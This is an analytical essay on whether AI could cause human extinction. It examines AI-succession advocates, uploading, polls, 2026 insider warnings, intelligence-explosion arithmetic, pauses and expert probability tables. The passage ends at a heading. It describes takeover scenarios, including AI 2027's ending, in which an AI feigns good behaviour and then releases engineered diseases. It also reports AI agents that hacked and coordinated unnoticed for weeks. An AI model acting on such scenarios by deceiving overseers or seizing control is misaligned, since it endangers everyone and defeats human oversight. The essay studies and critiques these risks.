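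People could lose resources much faster. A person who earns 50 cents an hour for 2,000 hours a year makes $1,000. Solar panels on one person's share of the world's cropland could produce 75 kilowatts, worth about $6,600 a year even at one cent per kilowatt-hour. In an unregulated market, an AI company could easily outbid the person for the land that feeds them. Firms might also stop making fertiliser or maintaining water systems if people could no longer pay for them.

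High prices would hurt people who rent their land and buy their food, but they would not displace a farmer who owns a field or a tribe that never uses money. Governments could reserve farmland for food, and AI companies could build in deserts first. Replacing the last survivors would require somebody to evict them or make their surroundings unlivable, with no government still willing and able to stop it.

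That would almost certainly take longer than ten years, because AI would first have to replace people in most of the economy and in the armed forces, and then build enough industry to compete with them for land. It could happen within a hundred years. By then people would have lost the power to protect themselves, and their survival would depend, as it would after a sudden takeover, on whether the AI systems in control had any reason to leave them enough to live on.

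## Would people choose to be replaced?

Some people hope that AI will succeed humanity, and a few accept that humans might die out as a result. This would be a deliberate choice, at least by the people who built the successors, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it.

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. Sigal Samuel, who attended, writes in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. When Brad Carson, a former congressman, said that AI should remain a tool, Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that view.

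### Butler and Moravec

The idea that machines could succeed people is much older than computers. The English writer Samuel Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while living in New Zealand, and in June 1863 he sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. It traced "mechanical life" from the lever and the pulley to the machines of his day and argued that people were creating their own successors. Butler expected machines to treat people fairly kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would need people to look after them. He still called for people to destroy every machine. The letter was partly a joke, but it shows that someone can expect succession and still want to fight it.

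In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines replacing people. He expected robots with human-level intelligence to be common within 50 years, and thought they would eventually outcompete people. He regarded them as humanity's children, who would inherit its culture instead of its genes. He thought people could take pride in machines that outlived them and did things they never could, as parents do with their children.

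### Sutton and Faggella

The best-known defender of succession today is Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning. In 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people do not agree on how it should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
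3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The successors could be AI systems or people whose abilities AI had enhanced. Sutton sees their arrival as one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. He contrasts living things, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, with AI, which its designers can understand and improve. That description fits today's neural networks poorly, because developers train them without understanding much of what happens inside them.

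News coverage has sometimes made Sutton's position sound more extreme than it is. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay in October 2025, David A. Price called people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore reported on the essay under a much stronger headline, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity, and Sutton answered that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". The answer is relaxed, but it does not express a hope that everyone dies. Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and that any change should be voluntary.

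Sutton has been more enthusiastic elsewhere. In a June 2025 lecture in Singapore, he said that creating superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). In *The future of AI* (February 2026), he urged people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Faggella is more particular about what should replace people. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him defining a worthy successor as an entity with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive than all of humanity, and therefore more moral value. At the symposium he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked why people shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it further and have kinds of experience that people cannot imagine.

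Effective accelerationism, a movement that began in 2022, wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Samuel quotes its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, as writing that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

### Inevitable, good, or worth helping along?

These writers often claim that succession will happen, that it would be good, and that people should help bring it about, but each claim needs its own argument.

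The first is a prediction, and Sutton's four steps support it less firmly than he suggests. To stop AI development, the few countries and companies able to build superintelligence would have to agree on one restriction and enforce it. They would not need a world government or agreement about how to live. Countries with very different politics agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though AI is far more useful than those chemicals and would be harder to give up. The fourth step is also doubtful, because intelligence is only one source of power. The smartest scientists rarely run countries, and an AI trained to accept human control might not seek power.

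In a speech to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV rejected the idea that AI's future is inevitable (English text in Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*). He said that its future depends on people's choices, so they have a responsibility to guide, change and sometimes reject uses of AI. This does not show that people will manage to control AI. But calling something inevitable when people might still prevent it is dangerous, because those who believe it have less reason to try.

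Succession might be terrible even if it were certain. Everyone alive today will die, but that does not make death good or murder acceptable. Supporters of succession need to explain what makes a future valuable and why the successors' future would have that value. Patel pointed out to Sutton that the Nazis were human, so calling successors our offspring gives us no reason to hand power to them. Parents try to give their children decent values, even though they do not plan their children's whole lives.

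At a 2023 event in Toronto, Sutton argued that it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and that people should not resist their rise. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas added that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. People helped drive the dodo and the great auk extinct, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

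The third claim does not follow from the first two. If succession will happen anyway, helping can only change when it happens and who the successors are. Someone who cares about the result therefore has a strong reason to wait until they know how to make a good successor. Suppose a worthy successor would flourish for a billion years. A century's delay would shorten that time by one ten-millionth, so waiting would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than about one in ten million. This calculation leaves out people alive now, some of whom might die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured, but they would gain little from being replaced.

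Sutton's wish for voluntary change is also hard to reconcile with his prediction. If the most intelligent beings will gain power whatever people want, the change will be forced on anyone who objects. He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop in a particular way, but people who build a successor that ends human control impose a particular future on everyone else.

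### Merging with machines

Some supporters hope people will become the successors themselves. Elon Musk has said he founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly to help humanity merge with AI. Current implants let some paralysed people control a computer by thinking. A person with one is still human, and would probably remain so with an implant that improved their memory.

Uploading, which is much more radical, would mean scanning someone's brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce how it works. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a robot surgeon doing this while the patient was awake. The surgeon would scan a thin layer of brain, write a program that behaved the same way, and let the patient switch between the tissue and the program. Once the patient could not tell the difference, the surgeon would remove the tissue and move to the next layer. At the end the skull would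 be empty, and the person would supposedly be living in the computer.

Nobody is close to making a working copy of a human brain. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, over 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out some of what a working copy would need.

Whether the patient survives depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On a biological view, a person is a living animal, so they die with their body. On a psychological view, a person survives if their memories, character and plans continue, and a good enough upload would preserve those. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* argues against the psychological view. If a computer could run two copies of you and one was destroyed, you would be both alive and dead. Since that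 is impossible, the argument goes, selves cannot be duplicated and nobody can survive by uploading.

Derek Parfit responded to such puzzles by arguing that survival may not require strict identity. Two copies cannot both be you, but each could continue your memories and plans, and that might be what you should care about. Many people find this hard to accept when the original is still alive. If a scan left you unharmed, you would probably object to being killed, even if your copy was doing well.

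The same disagreement arises about humanity as a whole. One AI researcher at Faggella's symposium treated culture as the thing that has to survive. He told Samuel he was fine with humans not surviving, because AI systems had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

| What happens | Identity lies in biology | Identity lies in psychology | Identity lies in culture |
|---|---|---|---|
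| Everyone gets a brain implant | Humanity survives | Humanity survives | Humanity survives |
| Everyone uploads and their bodies die | Extinction | Survival, if uploading works | Survival, if the uploads carry on human culture |
| Separate AI systems replace everyone | Extinction | Extinction | Survival, if the AIs carry on human culture |

In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, the philosopher Émile Torres uses two terms that avoid some of this confusion. "Terminal extinction" means our species disappears forever, and "final extinction" means it also leaves no successors. The last two rows of the table would be terminal but not final extinction, though both would still be human extinction in the ordinary sense.

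Voluntary merging is unlikely to cause extinction by itself, because nearly everyone would have to choose it. If 99% of people uploaded and gave up their bodies, about 82 million people would still have theirs. A biologist at the symposium expected only a select group to make the transition. Everyone else's fate would then depend on how the new beings treated them.

### Consent, experience and attachment

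The people who would be replaced have not agreed to it. Sutton told Patel that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. He is right, but that is a reason to give them more say, and it hardly justifies making another irreversible decision without them. Succession also differs from ordinary parenthood, because having a child does not usually require the parents to disappear early and does not cause their neighbours to die out.

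A worse possibility is that the successors would feel nothing. They might build cities, prove theorems and write poems about joy without experiencing anything. If consciousness is what makes the future valuable, as Faggella's flame suggests, replacing people with such machines would destroy nearly everything worth preserving. We can't tell whether a machine is conscious from its intelligence. Asking it doesn't settle the question either, because a model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has them.

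Leo is confident that machines are tools and have no experiences. He told the researchers that giving them rights or legal personhood risks "obscuring human responsibility" and leaving people who are harmed to deal with "a faceless entity". His point about responsibility holds even if he is wrong about experience. If an AI company's product killed someone, the company should not be able to escape blame by treating the product as a person. Likewise, if particular people decided to replace humanity, they would be responsible even if they described it as the next stage of the universe.

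Other critics object to judging humanity from the universe's point of view. Samuel argues that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to one another. In 2015, she writes, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for opposing a future in which digital minds took over. The charge is that preferring humans just because they are human is a prejudice like racism. But parents who love their own child more than a cleverer stranger are not making a mistake, as long as they do not mistreat the stranger. Attachment to humanity can similarly justify refusing to build a replacement, though not cruelty to a conscious AI that already existed.

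*Alignment and Succession* makes the related argument that people may protect themselves and their descendants without first proving that they are objectively best. In reply, one commenter imagined a forest improved by advanced technology, where wolves and bears never attacked people, and said they would happily replace many poorer forests with it. But they would not replace every forest, because variety is valuable too. The value of variety is a good reason to let new kinds of mind exist alongside people rather than let people die out.

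### Torres's critique

Torres thinks a pro-extinction ideology has become influential in Silicon Valley. In an interview with Jacobin (2025), Torres said that many technology leaders, from Peter Thiel to Musk, see the replacement of people by digital "post-humans" as progress. According to Torres, some of them can sincerely say they oppose human extinction because they mean only final extinction, in which humanity dies out and leaves no successors.

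This warning about how people use the word is useful, but Torres's broad description can hide real differences. Musk argued against Page, and Tech Policy Press found no sign that Thiel favours replacing people with separate AI systems. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL" for a wider group of beliefs, from transhumanism to settling space. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label explains anything. Someone who wants people to live for 500 years may strongly oppose a future without people.

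In a paper, Torres divides views about the ethics of extinction into three kinds. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, such as the suffering and early deaths it involves. Further-loss views add the loss of everything humanity could have gone on to do. Pro-extinctionist views hold that extinction would be better in some way. On either of the first two views, it would be wrong for an AI to kill everyone. People who hold these two views can disagree about a peaceful extinction in which people freely choose to have no children, though someone with a further-loss view might accept even that if humanity's successors carried on what mattered.

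### What the public wants

In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Stuart Russell mentioned people who would like AI to replace humans altogether, and suggested taking a vote. Polls so far have mostly asked easier questions. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

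The margin of error on the 64% would be about two percentage points for a random sample of that size, but the question's wording matters more than sampling error. The figure combines people who would welcome superhuman AI once it was safe with people who never want it. Few respondents would have had a settled idea of what "superhuman AI" meant, and "proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with. The survey also covered only one country.

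The survey did not ask whether people wanted AI to replace them, and support for that is probably much lower than support for superhuman AI. Someone can want a machine that cures cancer without wanting machines to replace their grandchildren. The majority's condition that AI be controllable also conflicts with Sutton's view that people should not keep AI subordinate. Public opposition would protect people only if governments acted on it, because a few developers could build a successor without a vote.

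## Could it happen within ten years?

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts received more than 110 million views.

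Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. In his reply, which TechSpot reproduces, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought that Anthropic was trying its best but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

### What the warnings claimed

Hubinger's estimate is unusually clear because it is about extinction by about 2036 and does not depend on a condition such as "if someone builds superintelligence". According to Gaydio, a British radio station, he considers the risk from present models low. He is worried about AI that builds a smarter version of itself, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

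Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute who now works at the research organisation Resolution, gives a higher figure. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, but the deaths could come later, so this is not a ten-year estimate. He says he is not claiming precision, and chose 50% because several basic disagreements about AI are unresolved.

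Axios reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and thinks most people could then die. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

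| Person | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Everyone dies | End of the decade | None given ("could") |
| Hubinger | Everyone dies | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Irving | Everyone dies | None | About 50% |
| Christiano | Permanent loss of control, after which most people could die | Very near term | None given ("meaningful") |

Zeteo lists several others inside the companies who agreed with Coxon, including Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view. He does not hold that view himself, but he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he does not know how worried he should be.

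### Why many people were sceptical

Some critics thought the warnings were publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes a further suspicion that the companies want public alarm to lead to regulation too expensive for smaller rivals. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called the episode a "psy op".

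Coxon's finances fit that theory poorly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still has equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that pressure to race would make companies cut corners later.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Coxon was sincere but that campaigners probably helped spread his posts. Lambert considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, and would rather debate biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. He also thinks working at the leading AI companies distorts people's judgement, but concedes that many researchers there predicted AI's recent progress better than he did.

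A sincere insider can still be wrong about dates. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Three years later, it has not happened. Insiders know more than outsiders about what their models can do, but they have no special knowledge of how armies would respond to an AI or whether isolated communities would survive one.

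### What would have to happen by 2036

For AI to cause extinction by 2036, four things would have to happen in time:

1. Someone builds AI far more capable than people.
2. People fail to control it.
3. It gains the physical means to kill everyone, including people in remote places.
4. It has a reason to kill everyone, and does so before the end of 2036.

The table multiplies the probabilities of the steps for two imaginary forecasters. All the probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

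| Step | Worried forecaster | Running product | Sceptical forecaster | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI far beyond people | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Control fails | 30% | 18% | 5% | 1% |
| Physical means | 50% | 9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| A reason to kill everyone | 50% | 4.5% | 30% | 0.03% |

The forecasters' final figures differ by a factor of 150, although their estimates for any single step differ by at most a factor of six. They differ by a factor of three on how soon AI will far surpass people. If the sceptic accepted the worried forecaster's estimate for that step, the sceptic's final figure would rise only to 0.09%. Rapid progress in AI is therefore weak evidence of extinction by 2036 for someone who doubts the later steps.

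To reach 10%, the bottom of Hubinger's range, a forecaster could use 80% for the first step and 50% for each of the others. None of these numbers is absurd, but they also imply a 40% chance that people lose control of a vastly superior AI within ten years. The forecaster should therefore consider losing control four times as likely as extinction.

The deadline makes the last two steps harder. If superintelligence arrived in 2034, it would have two years to win control, build what it needed and find the survivors. Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover covers a much longer period.

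### The intelligence explosion

The main reason to expect superintelligence by 2036 is that AI might take over the work of improving AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

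In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. His dates were later than Good's, which proved too early. 2030 has not yet passed, and many people who work on AI now think Vinge could be right.

Whether self-improvement would explode depends on whether each advance makes the next one come faster. Suppose AI's research ability takes a year to double, and each later doubling takes *f* times as long as the one before. The time for *n* doublings, in years, is

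T = (1 − *f*^*n*) / (1 − *f*)

Suppose AI's ability first doubles in one year, and each later doubling takes *f* times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, which multiply ability by about 1,000, take 3.2 years if *f* is 0.7 and ten years if *f* is 1. If *f* is 1.3, because easy discoveries run out faster than ability grows, they take about 43 years. AI does the research in all three cases, so AI could improve itself without causing an intelligence explosion.

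Any part of the work that AI cannot speed up also limits the whole. If AI does a share *p* of research *s* times as fast as before and the rest continues at its old pace, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

An AI that did 90% of the work 100 times as fast would speed up research about ninefold, but if it did only half the work at that speed, research would go just under twice as fast. The work it didn't speed up might include long training runs, waiting for new chips, or managers deciding which experiments to run on scarce computers.

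### AI 2027 and its dates

The best-known account of a fast intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, in March 2027 an AI company develops a system that codes better than any person. By August it has one that does all AI research better than people do, and by December it has superintelligence. With these systems, AI methods improve 5 times as fast in March as they would with human researchers alone, 25 times as fast in August and about 2,000 times as fast in December.

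The story then has two endings. In one, the company slows down, finds that its AI is misaligned and builds a safer one, which leaves a small group with enormous power. In the other, the company continues because of competition with China. The AI behaves well while people build factories and a large robot workforce for it. In 2030 it releases engineered diseases that kill nearly everyone, and drones hunt the survivors.

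The second ending includes all four steps within about five years of publication, so it usefully describes what extinction by 2036 would involve. It is much weaker evidence that extinction will happen. Although detail makes a story feel more believable, each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

The writers never thought 2027 was certain. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and some of his colleagues expected it later. In November 2025, before most of the advances of 2026, he said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. A delay of three or four years would still leave the whole sequence within the ten-year period.

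Irving's dates are similar. In June 2026 he told Tom Reed, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that full superintelligence could arrive in two to three years. But he accepted that it could take 10 to 20 years, and he hopes it will.

AI researchers as a whole have given much later dates. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. On a separate question about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no firm view. The survey is also three years old, which is a long time in this field.

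### What AI could do in late 2026

AI has improved very quickly on problems with checkable answers. In July 2025 the best system scored about 5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, leading models scored under 1% in March 2026. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version, and 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

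AI systems can also work in teams on long projects. Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of AI agents, directed by one researcher, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

These results make an AI that can do most AI research by 2036 look much more likely than it did a few years ago. They are weaker evidence about work that a computer cannot check. Reed reports that Irving's largest uncertainty about timing is whether models will stay much better at tasks with easily verified answers than at "fuzzy" ones that need judgement, intuition and long-term planning. Irving thinks people put too much weight on this possible obstacle. Taking over the world is about as fuzzy as a task can be, since nobody can practise it thousands of times and check the answer.

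### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In September 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* still described AI that automatically improves itself as hypothetical. People already use AI to help build its successors, which is a weaker kind of self-improvement, but even people within one company disagree about how much this has sped up progress.

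Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). The company's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

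A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements may both be true, although they sound contradictory. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab could need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer work than the October report covered. Neither statement shows the acceleration that an explosion requires, though its early stages might look much like steady progress.

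Lambert expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement". He thinks AI agents will help a great deal where they are already superhuman, such as in mathematics and software, but have serious weaknesses in intuition and creativity. He also thinks people who make the usual argument underestimate how much human decisions about building models and allocating resources slow progress. He sees self-improvement mainly as a way to use more computing power to find a good recipe for the next model, and he expects much smaller gains than insiders do.

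His objection is strongest against an explosion in the next year or two. Over ten years, researchers have much more time to fix those weaknesses, and ordinary progress at the pace of 2025 and 2026 could produce superintelligence by 2036 without any explosion.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slower change in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that use those methods, and adoption, which happens only as people and organisations change how they work. They expect large economic and social effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

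Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electric power. Electric motors drove less than 5% of American factory machinery in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit until factory owners redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will face similar delays, especially in medicine and other areas where mistakes can kill people.

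"AI as Normal Technology" answers the objection that chatbots have spread quickly by arguing that what counts is how much people use them. In one 2024 survey, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. That share must have grown since, and it was never a good guide to AI companies, which adopt their own models almost immediately. An intelligence explosion could start inside a few laboratories before institutions such as hospitals had finished preparing their staff to use AI.

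Slow adoption offers more protection at the third step. An AI that runs power stations, chemical plants and armies already has the physical means to do harm, while one that mainly writes code has to acquire them. It might do so by hacking or by paying people, neither of which requires a customer's approval. But if governments and companies are slow to hand important systems over to AI, fewer of those systems will be available for an AI to seize by 2036.

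### Construction times

Factories take years to build, even with strong support. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. New mines often take well over a decade. An AI that had to replace human labour before it could kill everyone without endangering itself would need a great many factories and mines, as well as the robots that Cotra and Lee disagree about.

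Some projects go much faster. In 2024 Musk's company xAI built one of the world's largest AI computing centres in 122 days, partly by using an existing factory building. US aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944. A superintelligence might plan better than wartime officials did, and competing governments might gladly build whatever it designed.

Such an effort could fit into ten years if it began by about 2030, but probably not if it began in 2035. Construction time matters less for an engineered disease because making one requires a laboratory rather than an industry. However, a disease alone would probably leave survivors.

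### Would control fail in time?

Today's AI systems are far from capable of causing human extinction. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that they could not cause humanity to lose control of AI, according to Axios. But the report came out in February, before the Hugging Face attack and the release of the models that now lead most tests, and its judgment applies to the systems that existed then, not to those of 2030.

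The attack raised a new worry about how fast people would react. Lambert reads OpenAI's own account as showing that the models' misbehaviour developed over months and that the company did not know about some of the hacks for weeks. He blames competition, which leaves the laboratories with more to do than they can manage. One of his readers added that nobody had meant the AI agents to coordinate. People can recover from a slow response when the damage is small, but a delay of a few weeks could be decisive against a system that can copy itself and hide.

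Security experts argue that these known incidents call for tighter oversight, not panic, according to Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

Irving thinks the companies' plans might work. He says they combine training a model to have good character, using AI to help supervise AI, and watching closely for bad behaviour. But like Yudkowsky and Soares, he worries that methods tested on weaker systems may fail on superhuman ones.

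Irving gave Reed an example from DeepMind in about 2022. Researchers had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and it did so fairly well. After they trained it on some poetry, it still answered questions politely but would also write racist poems, because its good behaviour had not carried over to the new kind of task. Irving accepts that models now generalise much better than Sparrow did, but he worries that the jump to superhuman ability is larger than the jump from questions to poems.

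### Could people slow it down?

People could also change the timeline. In July 2026, more than 1,000 technology workers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI, according to Geo News. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. The three had worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI, which had recently fired them. They warn that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise safety concerns, which would weaken one source of pressure for caution.

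Companies have already made short pauses, such as OpenAI's two-week halt to training in August. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Anthropic and OpenAI suspended some tests after the summer's hacking incidents while they added monitoring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Smaller experiments are continuing. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

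The AI Futures Project's median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) was that Anthropic's six-week training pause would delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days. A pause at one company can have such a small effect because its rivals keep going and its own researchers can keep preparing.

A delay of a few days hardly changes the risk through 2036. If superintelligence has a 6% chance of arriving in any particular year around then, a three-day delay would lower the chance that it arrives before 2037 by about 0.05 percentage points, while a one-year delay would lower it by about six. A short pause could still be valuable if researchers used it to find a flaw in a model or if it made a joint pause easier to arrange.

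Irving told Reed that agreement among fewer than ten company heads and national leaders might be enough to slow development, but that the company heads want to act only if others do too. Coxon similarly complained to Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helps people at Anthropic justify pressing on. Irving also doubts that a pause would cost much in the short run, because businesses could spend years learning to use the models they already have.

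Governments are further from agreement. President Trump has said he does not want restrictions that would leave the United States second to China. His administration has firmly opposed global regulation, though it has delayed some recent models over national security concerns. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), his office proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. If Irving's shorter timeline is right, a compact signed at the end of that year would have six to 18 months to take effect before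 superintelligence arrived. If his longer one is right, governments would have at least eight years.

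## What probabilities do experts and forecasters give?

Axios reported Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Groups of forecasters and experts have mostly given much lower figures for the next ten years. Many of their best-known figures are for 2100 or for outcomes other than extinction.

Most of the group estimates come from four projects. The first is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes. The second is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed for the ninth time in May and June 2026. The third is AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The fourth collected estimates from 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk in February 2026, before a summit on the subject. Toby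 Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* contains the most widely quoted estimates by one person.

All the figures in the table are medians except Ord's.

| Source and date | Group | Cause | Deadline | Global catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction or another permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | – |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | – |
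| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | AI | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | – |
| Tournament, 2022 | 30 AI experts | AI | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | – |
| Tournament, 2022 | 30 AI experts | AI | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | – |
| Tournament, 2022 | 30 AI experts | AI | 2100 | 12% | 3% | – |
| LEAP, 2026, slow progress | Experts | AI | 2030 | 0.08% | – | – |
| LEAP, 2026, slow progress | Experts | AI | 2050 | 1% | – | – |
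| LEAP, 2026, slow progress | Experts | AI | 2100 | 2% | – | – |
| LEAP, 2026, rapid progress | Experts | AI | 2030 | 1% | – | – |
| LEAP, 2026, rapid progress | Experts | AI | 2050 | 5% | – | – |
| LEAP, 2026, rapid progress | Experts | AI | 2100 | 10% | – | – |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI advances | None | – | – | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 661 AI researchers | Failure to control AI | None | – | – | 10% |
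| AI Impacts, 2023 | 655 AI researchers | AI advances | 100 years | – | – | 5% |
| Summit, 2026 | 59 safety leaders | Any | 2100 | – | – | 25% |
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | AI | 2120 | – | – | 10% |
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Any | 2120 | – | – | 16.7% |

The figures in the last column cover different outcomes. AI Impacts asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the summit's organisers asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and Ord estimated the probability of any existential catastrophe. Someone could agree with any of these figures and still think extinction very unlikely.

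### The 2022 tournament

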